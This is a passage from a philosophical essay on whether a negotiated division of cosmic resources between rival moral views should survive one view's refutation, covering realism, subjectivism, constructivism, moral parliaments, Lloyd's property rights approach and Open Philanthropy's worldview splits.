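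In class notes from Pomona College, someone called Suzie objects that Waldron has shown only a right to be protected from some kinds of interference. She may be correct that this is less than a right to do wrong, but it is all that Daniel needs. The welfare group may argue with him, refuse to help him, and display the proof that he is mistaken as prominently as it likes, but it may not take his stars.

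The size of the share is a more serious problem. A lottery winner's choices shape his own life, which is much of the reason to protect them. Daniel's life would go much the same whether his group kept a thousand systems empty or billions he will never visit. Respect for his choices is a reason to protect his home, his way of life, and perhaps some stars he can see from his window, but it is a weak reason to leave billions of distant systems alone. For most of the fifty units, the case for honoring the share therefore depends on the promise.

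### When the holder accepts the refutation

Ruth, another member of the preservation group, has followed the arguments and now agrees that the stars should hold happy lives. If the share belonged to the preservation view, she lost her claim to it when she changed her mind, and somebody who took up the refuted view yesterday would have a better claim than she does. That is hard to believe, because Ruth's group gave up its chance at the other half of the stars and the newcomer gave up nothing. Besides, nobody can make a promise to a view or wrong it by breaking one. Even if the agreement reserves half the stars "for preservation", the welfare group must owe it to some people to keep the agreement.

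If the agreement gave the stars to Ruth's group outright, its members can use them as they like. A homeowner whose insurer pays for a burned house can often spend the money on a flat in another town. Likewise, Ruth still has a claim after changing her mind, and she can fill her stars with happy lives or invite the welfare group to do it.

The agreement may instead have said that those stars would stay untouched. Margalit notes that "compromise" originally meant a mutual promise, and in this case the preservation group has also promised how it will use its half, so it would need the welfare group's consent to change that use. The welfare group would gladly agree to happy lives there, but it could fairly refuse if Ruth wanted to build warships, since it might have demanded better terms from neighbors who were going to be armed.

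Ruth shares the half with Daniel, who hasn't changed his mind. Suppose 60% of the preservation group now agrees with her. If the majority can redirect everything, all 100 units go to happy lives and Daniel loses the insurance he agreed to. If every member has a veto, the group's 50 units stay empty. If the converts can redirect only their proportional part, they move 30 units, so happy lives get 80 in total and Daniel's side keeps 20.

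The Free Church of Scotland had this problem in 1900, when most of its members joined another church and a small minority refused. Both sides claimed the property. In 1904 the House of Lords gave it to the minority, reasoning that the church held the property in trust for its original principles and that the majority had departed from them. But the minority had far more buildings than it could use, and Parliament passed a law the next year to divide the property between the two sides.

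The Lords' approach would give Daniel all 50 units if the preservation group had pooled its stars solely to keep them untouched. Without such a commitment, dividing the units proportionally seems fairer, because Ruth gave up as much for the division as Daniel did. A proportional split also suits a realist, since each person who comes to accept the truth can act on it without forcing anyone else to. If Daniel later changes his mind too, nobody will be left to object, and happy lives can fill the whole half without anyone breaking a promise.

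## Why anti-realists tend to keep the share in place

The realist case for taking back the preservation group's half began with the premise that one of the two views is correct for everybody. Anti-realists reject that premise. If there are no moral truths apart from what people want or would conclude, anyone who says that reflection has refuted the preservation view has to explain what is wrong with it and for whom. Anti-realists have several explanations, but on most of them Daniel, who wants the stars left alone whether or not that is right, could follow the whole argument without learning that he had made a mistake.

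### What could refute a view

On the simplest kind of subjectivism, "empty stars are better" is true when Daniel says it, because he prefers them, and false when a member of the welfare group says it. Daniel can still be wrong about ordinary facts, such as whether a supernova has already destroyed a planet he is guarding. But no argument about the value of happy lives can show that his preference for untouched planets is mistaken. His view would become false only if he stopped preferring them, and he would then no longer hold it.

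Joe Carlsmith's *Subjectivism and moral authority* gives the example of an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If what an agent should do depends on what it happens to care about, the AI should make paperclips. Carlsmith finds such views fairly plausible, but says that others think they leave out something central, the authority that morality seems to have over everyone. The welfare group would need that kind of authority to tell Daniel that his share has lapsed.

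Idealized subjectivism leaves more room for error, because it counts Daniel's view as mistaken if he would give it up after idealized reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Carlsmith imagines a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot without feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring. Daniel's love of empty planets might rest on a similar mistake.

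But his mistake would refute the view only for him and for others who would give it up on reflection. Whether the welfare view survives depends on its own holders' reflection, so both views could survive. Suppose each has a 70% chance, independently of the other. Then both survive 49% of the time and neither does 9% of the time. Exactly one survives only 42% of the time, so a division that gives everything to the one correct view would usually have no such view to give it to.

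Constructivists have to say how much the result of their reasoning procedure depends on the values people start with. Sharon Street thinks it depends on them almost entirely. On her view, a person's reasons are whatever follows from the values they already have, together with the facts. Her critics raise the case of an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose values contain no hidden conflict. Street accepts that he would have reason to torture people. An undecided reader, commenting on a post by exapologist (2013), counts the case as a potential difficulty for the theory and notes that part of Street's reply is to set aside certain linguistic intuitions. If even this Caligula has made no mistake, Daniel, whose plans hurt nobody, has probably made none either.

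Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, thinks everyone who reasons well must end up with the same basic commitments. She argues that people have reasons to act because they value themselves under some description, such as parent or scientist. If they ask why those descriptions matter, their only remaining answer is that they are creatures who need reasons to act, so they must value their own humanity. And because people can share reasons, they must value everyone else's humanity too. Critics especially dispute this last step. If the argument works, even Caligula is committed to respecting his victims, and the verdict against him holds for everyone although no moral facts exist independently of people who reason.

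Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism tries to give expressivists a use for the idea of refutation. They seem to lack one because they take moral claims to express attitudes, as a cheer does, and a cheer can't be refuted. Quasi-realists start from attitudes and aim to make sense of the things realists say, including "I believe the stars should stay empty, but I might be mistaken." According to *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (2015), Blackburn's standard account is that someone who says this is worried that some improvement would lead them to abandon the belief. Daniel might learn more, for instance, or get over a prejudice.

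Andy Egan's *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) raises a challenge about beliefs that would survive every such improvement. Suppose Daniel's belief would survive every change he would count as an improvement. A member of the welfare group can still call him mistaken, because she is judging by her own standards. But to doubt the belief himself, Daniel would have to worry that some improvement might change his mind, and none would. So each quasi-realist has to conclude that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but that they themselves can't be.

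*Gibbardian Humility* (2014) treats this as a charge of smugness, and replies that the worry is manageable once we consider what sort of vice smugness is. The reply is plausible about conduct, since someone who listens to critics and distrusts her own confidence isn't smug, whatever her theory implies about a remote case in which she has already made every improvement. It helps less with dividing the stars. After ten thousand years of thought, each group could sincerely call the other's view refuted, and neither would be misusing the word. If they had agreed only that a refuted view loses its share, each would think it was entitled to the other's half.

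However, quasi-realism doesn't require anyone to let Daniel keep his stars. A quasi-realist in the welfare group can say that he is wrong and that his share should end, and mean it as firmly as a realist would. She can also say that breaking a promise to him would be wrong. Her choice depends on her moral opinions, not on her quasi-realism.

J. L. Mackie's error theory has the oddest result, because it implies that "distant stars should hold happy lives" and "distant stars should stay empty" are both false. Reflection that established this would refute both views. A division that rewarded the vindicated view would then reward neither, and one that punished refuted views would take away both halves.

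For an error theorist, "people ought to keep their promises" is also false, so she can't use it to defend the share. That leaves bargaining over what each group wants. The earlier calculations about insurance still work, because they depend only on preferences and odds. An error theorist who fears losing everything has the same reason as anyone else to sign an early division. Whether she honors it after winning depends on what she cares about, and many error theorists hate breaking their word.

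### Whether reflection would bring the groups together

These differences would matter less if everyone who reflected for long enough reached the same view. An anti-realist could then call that view vindicated and mean nearly what a realist means. Will MacAskill has been surprised by how many people expect something like this convergence, including people with quite anti-realist views. They think even a world ruled by one person would have a good chance of ending up close to the best it could be.

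In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against this expectation. The problem is clearest under simple subjectivism, where other people would converge on what is right by your standard only if they adopted your present preferences. They can't do that for everyone at once, because each person wants not to starve much more than they want people in general not to starve, and these wishes favor different people.

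Idealized subjectivists have reason to doubt that different people's reflection would converge. It would if there were one objectively correct way to reflect and everybody followed it. But somebody who became a subjectivist because she was suspicious of objective moral correctness will probably be suspicious of this too, and may ask why she should follow the official procedure when she prefers another. If people each reflect in the way they prefer, they will make many choices about how to reflect that could lead them to different conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill call these choices free parameters, because facts and consistency don't force people to set them alike.

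Some of the free parameters are ethical. Two people who have both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds and sizes of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. People who aren't utilitarians face further choices, such as whether anything besides welfare matters, how to trade one good against another, and how quickly the value of each good levels off.

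The reflective procedure itself has free parameters. People whose preferences conflict have to decide how to resolve the conflict, or whether to care about consistency at all. They also have to decide how much an intuition should count against a simple theory, which arguments are persuasive, and how far they are willing to depart from their current values.

Two people can be likely to agree on each choice and still be unlikely to agree on all of them. If they face 20 choices in ethics and have a 90% chance of agreeing on each, independently of the others, they agree on all 20 about 12% of the time. Adding ten choices about how to reflect lowers the chance to about 4%. These figures are invented and probably exaggerate the problem, since people who agree about one such question often agree about the next. Humans also share a lot of psychology. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this isn't nearly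 enough to produce agreement, which they compare to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

How much their argument proves depends on how exact the agreement has to be. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to bring about a future nearly as good as possible, and they assume, from an earlier essay in their series, that very few futures are that good. The two groups' dispute is cruder. It is about whether stars should be full or empty, and people could agree on that even if they disagreed on all thirty choices.

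Even so, agreement on happy lives might not remove the need to divide the stars. If the whole preservation group converts, its members may now want their half for a kind of happiness that the welfare group considers hardly worth having. If every star matters equally to both groups and each kind of happiness requires its own brains, the groups' aims conflict about as much as before.

Realism makes shared belief more likely, because something outside people could lead them to the same view. The arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than those for any other, or people who had a good experience might thereby become inclined to believe that it was good. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think realism makes people less likely to be motivated to act on the correct view, since the truth could be far from anything they already wanted. Under subjectivism, morality stays close to what each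 person wants, so motivation is more likely, but people want different things and so are less likely to agree. The conditional division worked so well in the realist model because both groups had the same correct belief and wanted to act on it.

A popular middle position is that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible than either extreme. If the target is very narrow, shared human preferences are too weak to bring all humans to it, and anything strong enough to do so would probably be a feature of the world that could also draw aliens and AIs to it. The middle position is easier to believe, though, for a question as crude as whether to fill the stars.

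### Whose reflection counts

One person's reflection may not give one answer either. Carlsmith had long treated idealized subjectivism as his best guess, but *On the limits of idealized values*, which Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, is largely about his doubts. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favorite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which are probably not conscious. He can't explain the appeal, except to say it is a bit like happiness. Ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

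A realist can ask whether galaxy Joe has found the truth or gone mad. An idealized subjectivist can't check him that way, since what is valuable for Joe just is whatever the right kind of idealized Joe would value. So she needs another way to tell the right kind from the wrong kind. Galaxy Joe's approval of the process that made him isn't enough, because a brainwashed person might approve of the brainwashing.

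Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the reflection process. The first is to give everybody full information, whether or not they want it. But people with full information may still not know how to resolve conflicts among their values, and the order in which they learn things may change their conclusions. The second is to choose the process according to each person's present attitudes, but people are often torn about how they want to reflect, and this method gives them no way to discover that they have chosen badly. The third is to use the process that a person would choose after ideal reflection. This is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best.

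Suppose the welfare group simulates Daniel's reflection a thousand times. He usually gives up preservation if he meets people from crowded, happy worlds early on, but usually keeps it if he spends his first century alone among the planets. An agreement that ended his share if he "would abandon his view on reflection" would give no clear result, and more simulations wouldn't help, because nothing determines which order of experiences is right.

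Carlsmith thinks some choices can still be mistakes. He may have many possible idealized selves, but hardly any of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible, so devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake for him. Similarly, if every sensible kind of reflection led the small sect's members to drop their founder's portrait, an idealized subjectivist could fairly say that reflection had refuted the sect's view.

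Even then the members might refuse to go along. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject such a self. He thinks people should treat their idealized selves as advisers and decide how far to listen to each. Forethought gives a milder example, in which someone buying a partner's birthday present strongly suspects that, after countless years of reflection, they could no longer justify favoring one person over everyone else. They may well buy the present anyway.

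Some anti-realists argue that people should defer to reflection in case all the procedures converge, since nothing is lost if they don't. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replies that this is good advice mainly for people whose values are still vague. Daniel has a definite aim, and deferring could replace it with the fairly arbitrary result of whichever procedure he happened to pick. If he is free to ignore his wiser self, it is hard to see how the welfare group could cite that self as grounds for taking his stars.

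### Compromise when only preferences conflict

These arguments remove a reason to end the share without yet giving a reason to keep it. David Enoch, a realist, gives one while arguing that the alternatives to realism are false.

Enoch's argument in *How Objectivity Matters* begins with a principle he calls Impartiality. Suppose two friends are spending the afternoon together, and one wants to play tennis while the other wants to see a film. They should take turns or toss a coin, because one friend's preference matters no more than the other's. If subjectivism is true, moral disputes are also clashes of preference, so people should compromise in those too. But few people would toss a coin to decide whether somebody gets to torture a dog. Enoch concludes that non-objectivist theories, among which he includes expressivism, have very implausible results.

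A subjectivist could accept the principle and apply it to the stars, where the result isn't implausible. One group wants the stars full, the other wants them empty, and giving each a share is much like taking turns. If the groups reflected further and learned only more about what they wanted, neither would gain a reason to demand the rest. On this argument, the preservation group should have some share even if nobody had signed an agreement.

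The dog is still a problem for the subjectivist, though perhaps not a fatal one. Manne and Sobel see no argument that a theory is much worse for failing to accommodate Enoch's reasoning. A review of Enoch's book *Taking Morality Seriously* suggests that what counts as an impartial solution depends on whether the conflict is a moral one. Someone who protects the dog can say that she is counting the dog's interests, not ranking her own preferences above the torturer's. She could give the same kind of reason for stopping the ordeal group, which wants to keep people in constant pain, but not for objecting to Daniel, because nobody lives on his stars.

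Impartiality doesn't determine how large Daniel's share should be. Half each is fair between two groups, but if the preservation group has a thousand members and the welfare group has a billion, it is very generous to each preservationist. So Impartiality explains why a subjectivist might think the preservation group should have something, but the reason it should have half is the agreement.

### What the disagreement depends on

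Realists and anti-realists come to different conclusions about the share mainly because they tend to answer three other questions differently:

1. Does the verdict hold for everyone, or only for people with certain starting values?
2. Do the parties want what is right, whatever it is?
3. Does anyone still hold the refuted view?

The table shows each position's answer to the first question and what usually follows for a preservation group made up of people like Daniel. It omits any reasons that come from the promise itself.

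| Position | What would refute the preservation view | Would that refute it for Daniel? | What tends to happen to the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Showing that happy lives really are the better use of the stars | Yes, even if he doesn't care | The case for ending it is strong |
| Simple subjectivism | A change in its holder's preferences | Only if his own preferences change | It stays |
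| Idealized subjectivism | Showing that its holder would drop it after ideal reflection | Only if his own reflection would lead there | It usually stays |
| Street's constructivism | A conflict with its holder's other values | Only if his values conflict | It usually stays |
| Korsgaard's constructivism | A conflict with what everyone who acts for reasons must value | Yes | It can end |
| Expressivism | Nothing apart from the attitudes of whoever is judging | Yes by the welfare group's standards, no by his | It depends on the judge's other moral attitudes |
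| Error theory | Showing that all moral claims are false | Yes, but the welfare view fails as well | The groups bargain |

For people who find the idea of moral realism confused, Forethought suggests rephrasing the first question. They can ask whether beings with very different starting points, such as humans, aliens and AIs, would converge on the same moral view under the right conditions, and whether they themselves would endorse that view. Two groups could agree on the answers while disagreeing about whether moral facts exist.

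Korsgaard's row shows that the division between realists and anti-realists doesn't quite match the division between those who would end the share and those who would keep it. Suppose the welfare group and the ordeal group had divided the stars, agreeing that a group would lose its share if reflection refuted its view. A Korsgaardian could argue that anyone who values anything must value humanity, so the ordeal group's own commitments rule out what it plans to do to people. She could then end its share as confidently as a realist would. Street could tell only those members whose other values conflicted with the plan that their commitments ruled it out.

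The Korsgaardian would find it harder to take Daniel's half. She argues that people should respect humanity, but it isn't obvious that this respect extends to lives that never begin. Kantians are also notoriously strict about promises. She would have to show that wanting empty stars conflicts with valuing humanity, and even then she would probably want a clause in the agreement that let her act on that conclusion.

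A realist can also honor the share, usually because of the promise. Enoch offers another reason. According to Manne and Sobel, he thinks people should sometimes compromise even about matters of fact, especially when they are no better justified than the person who disagrees with them. This gives two realists a good reason to share the stars while the question is open. But once reflection has vindicated the welfare view, its holders are better justified than Daniel, so they need the promise or something like it as a reason to honor the share.

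People who share a theory can also answer the second question, about motives, differently. A realist like Daniel will want insurance against being refuted, and a realist like Ruth won't. Ruth's motive does less to bring idealized subjectivists together. Two of them may each want to do whatever is right, but if what is right for each depends on their own reflection, they may be aiming at different things.

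Something similar could happen even if moral facts exist. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses communities whose moral words pick out slightly different properties. Each could have true beliefs in its own terms, but they could still clash over whether to kill somebody, and for practical purposes they might as well disagree about whether they ought to. If the welfare group and the preservation group meant different things by "right", each could know and want what was right in its own sense, and they would still need to divide the stars.

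On the third question, realists and anti-realists expect different outcomes even when everyone in the preservation group has changed their mind. A realist expects the converts to have moved toward the truth, which the welfare group already holds, so they will gladly fill their stars with happy lives. An anti-realist doesn't expect this, because someone who stops wanting empty stars may start wanting cathedrals or wild ecosystems. The preservation view could die out while its former holders still claimed their half for something else.

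Groups that disagree about whether moral realism is true could make the shares depend on the answer. In one of Forethought's examples, Adam agrees to pay Annie if extensive reflection by AI concludes that moral realism is roughly correct, and Annie agrees to pay Adam if it doesn't. Annie accepts because doing good matters more to her if realism is correct. MacAskill similarly thinks he is much more likely to have cosmic-scale ambitions if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, and that otherwise his reflective preferences would probably be closer to common sense.

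Suppose the welfare group feels the same way. It values each of the 100 units four times as much if realism is true, while the preservation group values them equally either way, and both groups think realism has a 50% chance of being true. If every star counts the same to each group, a fixed even split is worth 125 to the welfare group and 50 to the preservation group. They could instead agree that the welfare group gets 80 units if realism is true and 15 if it isn't. This deal is worth 167.5 to the welfare group and 52.5 to the preservation group, so both gain. The preservation group would then get 85 units if realism were found to be false, even though nobody would have shown that the stars should be empty.

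## When the rival views belong to one undecided person or institution

Nora owns a hundred star systems and can't decide what to do with them. She thinks there is a 60% chance that they should hold happy lives and a 40% chance that they should stay untouched. No rival threatens to take them from her. She could still divide them, using sixty for happy lives and leaving forty untouched, but she might later become certain that all of them should hold happy lives.

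The strongest reason to leave Daniel his half was that the welfare group had promised it to him, but Nora has made no promise to anyone. If she ought to keep the forty systems empty after changing her mind, the reason must come from the division itself or from some advantage in sticking to her plans.

### A parliament in one head

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) suggest that someone like Nora should imagine a parliament of moral theories, an idea they credit to Nick Bostrom. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it (how likely she thinks it is to be true). If the parliament has a hundred seats, sixty delegates want happy lives and forty want untouched stars. They bargain, trade votes on one question for votes on another, and then vote, and Nora does what they decide.

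Under ordinary majority voting, sixty delegates out of a hundred could ignore the other forty. So Newberry and Ord have the delegates bargain as though each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives the majority a reason to bargain with a minority that has 40% of the votes. In their main example, Kira is choosing her dinner. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare and want the pork pie, which she would enjoy most. Others would accept linguine with clams, but ten think that even clams matter and want lentil curry. Newberry and Ord expect the curry to win because none of the delegates strongly objects to it.

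Once the delegates have voted, however, there is no lottery, and the option with the most votes wins. Real legislators would soon notice the trick, but Newberry and Ord stipulate that these delegates never do. Lying to forty real people about how their votes will count would wrong them, but deceiving Nora's delegates wrongs nobody, because they are only a way for her to think. For the same reason, it is hard to see how she could wrong them by breaking their deals.

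Nora may still need to know when to break them. Newberry and Ord mostly set this aside by imagining that the parliament appears in mid-session whenever a decision comes up, and they leave for later work the question of when it should repeal earlier policies. If the parliament considers each decision separately, its delegates can't give way on something that matters little to them in return for something that matters a lot. A single session covering Nora's whole life would allow every such trade, but nobody could work out the result. If a session covers several decisions but not her whole life, a change in her credences will sometimes leave a deal half carried out.

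### A deal half carried out

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) discusses a case from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work that makes human extinction less likely. She splits her credence evenly between total utilitarianism and a common-sense view. The utilitarian side slightly prefers killing the one, but cares much more about preventing extinction. The common-sense side slightly prefers helping the homeless, but cares much more about not killing. So the two sides trade, and Jenny lets the two die and gives the money to prevent extinction.

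Now suppose that Jenny lets the two die on Monday, and that the utilitarian delegates agree to this in return for the donation. By Tuesday, before she has given the money away, an excellent argument has convinced her that utilitarianism is false. She now thinks that the homeless should have the money.

If a utilitarian friend had shared both decisions with Jenny and given way on the first, she would owe the friend the donation whatever she now thought of utilitarianism. But in fact Jenny is the only person who could insist on the deal, so she can release herself from it and should give the money to the homeless.

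Jenny's change of mind may look suspiciously convenient. Someone who stops believing a moral theory whenever it requires a sacrifice will never act on it. Jenny would be wise to check the argument again, or to wait a month and see whether she still finds it convincing. But these precautions only guard against self-deception, so if she is still convinced after taking them, she has no further reason to make the donation.

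In Kaczmarek and colleagues' theory, the moral marketplace, each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives trade whenever both sides gain. A deal can cover any plan the person can decide on now, which includes both of Jenny's choices but not the rest of her life. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply the theory to credences that stay the same throughout, and they don't say what should happen to a deal when credences change.

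### Tom and Eve's bet

Delegates can also bet on facts. Wei Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, asks whether he should honor such a bet even though his delegates never made it. ("Astronomical waste" is the good that people lose by leaving the universe's resources unused.)

His example begins with two separate people. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, and Eve is an egoist who wants her benefits soon. They think it equally likely that the universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ computations before it runs down, or that it can support at least 3^^^3, a number that would take more than seven trillion threes to write as a tower of exponents. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, and if it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000.

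Eve gains $450,000 on average, and Tom loses the same amount. He still gains by his own standard if a dollar does more than ten times as much good in the large universe, and he thinks it does vastly more.

Dai then applies the case of Tom and Eve to a single person, himself. When he thought the universe might be enormous, his utilitarian delegates should have traded their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Physicists' best guess is now that the universe is small, so delegates who care little about astronomical waste should now control his parliament. Yet he still cares about it. He says that either his parliament wasn't meeting at the time or his delegates weren't clever enough to make the trade.

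Dai wonders whether he should act as if they had made it. He takes this seriously because of updateless decision theory, under which an agent should follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned what it now knows. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, he restates the argument and grants that a total utilitarian may not accept it.

A utilitarian has good grounds to refuse. The real Tom would owe Eve the million if he had signed the agreement, but Dai's delegates signed nothing, and as we saw with Dworkin's painting, a contract that someone merely would have signed creates little obligation. Dai would also be giving up his concern for the only universe he has in return for votes in a universe that doesn't exist.

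The argument looks stranger still when the unknown fact is a person's position in life. Some moral theories give most weight to whether each person keeps the moral rules, and others to how much good everyone does in total. On one plausible assumption about how unequal influence is, the least influential 75% of people account for only about 38% of the expected good. Delegates who didn't know how influential their person would become could therefore agree that she should follow the rules if she is ordinary and promote the total good if she becomes an important leader. Ordinary people would then refrain from lying, while leaders would hire economists and hardly worry about their own lies. A newly elected president should probably distrust an argument that she is now free to lie because of a deal nobody actually made.

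### Losing a bet and losing the argument

Suppose Dai's delegates really had made the bet. The discovery that the universe is small would still not show that utilitarianism is false. Dai could find it as plausible as ever, in which case the utilitarian delegates would still be in his head, without votes and wanting them back. They would have lost power through bad luck, like a group that has lost its fleet.

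The number of utilitarian delegates in Jenny's parliament depended on her credence in utilitarianism, which is now zero, so none are left. All the remaining delegates want the money to go to the homeless. After a complete refutation, nobody is left to ask for the refuted view's share, whereas after a lost bet there is at least a dispute to settle between delegates who want to keep the deal and those who want to break it.

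Dai has a reason to let his delegates bet. If they can't, he may choose one option when another is at least as good according to all his theories and better according to some. But if they can, he may end up ignoring a theory that he still thinks is quite likely to be true. He says this has made him more skeptical of the parliament, though he thinks other ways of handling moral uncertainty face the same problem.

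One reader replied to Dai that the delegates should never transfer resources unconditionally, and should instead agree to allocate them according to what people later discover. The reader added that seats in the parliament, unlike resources, can't be wasted, so the delegates don't need to give the seats away for good. Another reader pointed out that both sides might want the less flexible deal. Eve's delegates always want Tom's to have less power, and Tom's will gladly give up power in a small universe to get more in a large one.

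Both replies are partly right. Tom and Eve's deal already depends on the size of the universe, but it doesn't depend on what anyone later learns about ethics. Suppose Dai's utilitarian delegates sell all their votes, the universe turns out to be small, and Dai then becomes certain that utilitarianism is correct. It would be absurd for him to keep ignoring the one theory he believes because its delegates once made a bad bet, so a sensible deal would return their votes.

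A third reader thought the parliament had a general problem with time. If it settles choices one at a time, it misses trades between them, but if it settles them all at once, it has no obvious way to respond when the person learns more about ethics. The reader's best suggestion was for delegates to bargain over complete policies, with a branch for every way the person's credences might change, each weighted by its probability. The reader admitted that this would be even messier.

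Deals may be unnecessary when the discovery is about facts. In another reply to Dai, a hypothetical philanthropist plans to split her money between helping people now and helping the distant future. If she learns that the universe is enormous, she should shift money toward the future simply because it will do more good there.

### Rewriting old contracts

Lloyd's earlier paper, *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, answers this directly. It also gives each theory a representative who owns resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. If she has largely rejected a theory, Lloyd thinks its representative's contractual rights should shrink too, because "the dead hand of her past credences" shouldn't govern her. To decide what to do today, she should imagine that she had always had today's credences and evidence, work out what the representatives would have agreed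 to, and carry out today's part of that agreement.

One of his examples shows how both sides can gain from such an agreement. A person has 100 units to spend in each of two periods. The first theory gives 10 points to each unit spent on a project available only in the first period, and 1 point to each unit spent on a project available only in the second. The second theory reverses these scores. Both theories give 2 points to each unit spent on a third project, which is available in both periods. If the person's credence is evenly split between the theories and the representatives don't trade, each theory's score is 750. If the first representative controls all the spending in the first period and the second controls all the spending in the second, each score is 1,100.

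Suppose the person spends the first year's money as agreed and then loses confidence in the second theory. Lloyd doesn't work out this version, but his rule gives the following results:

| Credence in the second theory by the second year | Units for its favorite project under the old contract | Units under Lloyd's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | about 51 |
| 1% | 100 | about 5 |
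| 0% | 100 | 0 |

At 10% credence, the second representative would give up her small say over the first year for anything above about 11 units in the second. The first would offer up to 90, and the bargaining rule Lloyd tentatively adopts gives the midpoint, about 50. So the representative of a theory that the person now thinks unlikely can still get much more than a tenth of the second year's money, because that year matters so much more to her. None of that money is repayment for what she gave up in the first year. If the person's credence falls to zero, she gets nothing.

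This is a sensible way for one person to treat a refuted view, or a view she has partly lost confidence in. In the second case, she still thinks the theory might be right, so she has a reason to leave it some influence, and that reason weakens as her confidence falls.

Lloyd's rule is less convincing when the news is about facts. In another of his examples, a person has 100 units of money now and a 20% chance of receiving 100 more. One representative dreads what the other would do with the extra money, so she gives up her say over the present money in return for control of about 75 of the later units. But if the money arrives, Lloyd would let her control only about 55, because the two would have agreed on 55 if they had known it was coming. He thinks no theory should benefit from the person's earlier ignorance.

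But insurance always works that way. If Nora rewrites every contract as though its parties had always known the outcome, her representatives can't insure each other. They only think they can, because Lloyd has them believe that she will rigorously enforce their contracts about later choices. He deceives them much as Newberry and Ord deceive their delegates. That wrongs nobody, but it means his rule treats an unlucky theory the same as one that turned out to be wrong.

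### Delegates who don't want to know

If Nora left the decision to the delegates, they might not agree to lose their shares when their views are refuted. A delegate for preservation wants stars to stay empty, and she gains nothing if Nora discovers that they shouldn't. In this respect every delegate is like Daniel, even if the person who imagines them is like Ruth and wants to do what is right, whatever it is.

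Lloyd's oracle example shows how much this matters. A person has 100 units to spend and splits her credence evenly between two theories. Under each theory, a unit is worth 10 points if spent on the project that theory favors, −10 if spent on the project the other favors, and 9 if spent on a compromise. Without further information, the theories' representatives agree to spend everything on the compromise, which is worth 900 points under each theory. For a fee, an infallible oracle will tell her which theory is true, and she will then spend everything on the project that theory favors.

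Lloyd assumes that each representative is certain of her own theory. Each therefore expects the oracle to support her and bring her 1,000 points, so both want to consult it for any fee below 100. If each instead thought her theory was only 50% likely to be true, as the person does, she would expect an average of zero, since she would get 1,000 points if the oracle supported her and lose 1,000 if it didn't. Both would then choose the compromise and refuse to hear the oracle even for free.

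For two real groups like this, refusing to consult the oracle would be reasonable insurance, and an agreement to ignore it might well bind them. But when the groups are only imagined members of one person's parliament, she would be refusing to learn what is right to protect people who don't exist. If she wants to do what is right, she should consult the oracle and overrule her parliament. The conditional division, which puts everything toward the vindicated view, suits her for the same reason it suited two groups who wanted to do what is right, and she doesn't need anyone else's consent.

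But perhaps Nora loves both happy lives and empty planets, as someone might love both opera and football, and isn't really uncertain. In that case she can, like Daniel, keep wanting the forty systems empty whatever the argument shows, and if she stops wanting that, she can do something else with them.

### Foundations that divide their money

Some institutions already divide their resources among moral views. As Kaczmarek and colleagues mention, Open Philanthropy, which advised Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna on giving away billions of dollars, spread its grants across several "worldviews", broad outlooks that mix moral values with ideas about evidence. On one worldview only humans matter, and on another animals matter too.

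In 2018 the organization was considering two ways to model its worldviews. It could treat them as beliefs, assign each a probability, and spend money wherever the expected good was greatest. Or it could treat them as agents with different goals, give each a share of the money, and let them make agreements.

It gave a hypothetical example with $100 million to spend. Each dollar spent on getting hens out of cages improves 1,000 years of chicken life, while it takes $500 to improve one year of human life by as much. There is an even chance that a chicken counts for 1% as much as a human and an even chance that it counts for nothing, so on average it counts for 0.5%. A dollar then does 2,500 times as much expected good if it goes to chickens. Suppose the organization later becomes much less confident that chickens matter, and finally certain that they don't. The table shows how much of the $100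 million would go to chickens:

| Chance that chickens matter | Worldviews as beliefs | Worldviews as agents, with shares that follow credence | Worldviews as agents, with fixed equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| 5% | $100 million | $5 million | $50 million |
| 0% | $0 | $0 | $50 million |

If Open Philanthropy treats worldviews as beliefs, there is no agreement to honor, and chickens get all the funding until the chance that they matter falls below 0.02%, when they get none. If it treats worldviews as agents, the split depends on what the agents agreed to. Agents who had agreed to fixed shares would keep funding chickens even after everyone at the foundation had stopped believing that chickens matter. Open Philanthropy leaned toward using agents, but also wanted to account for how plausible each worldview was. It suggested judging plausibility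 by the chance that one would endorse the worldview after a long process of reflection. By that standard, a refuted worldview would lose its share.

Open Philanthropy was also willing to honor some deals that its worldviews had never made. For example, a worldview focused on the long-term future and one focused on the present might have agreed that the long-term one would get more money if the risk of civilizational collapse turned out to be high, and less if it turned out to be low. These imaginary deals are easier to accept than Dai's because they send money where there is unusually good work to do, which would be a good reason to send it there even without an imagined deal.

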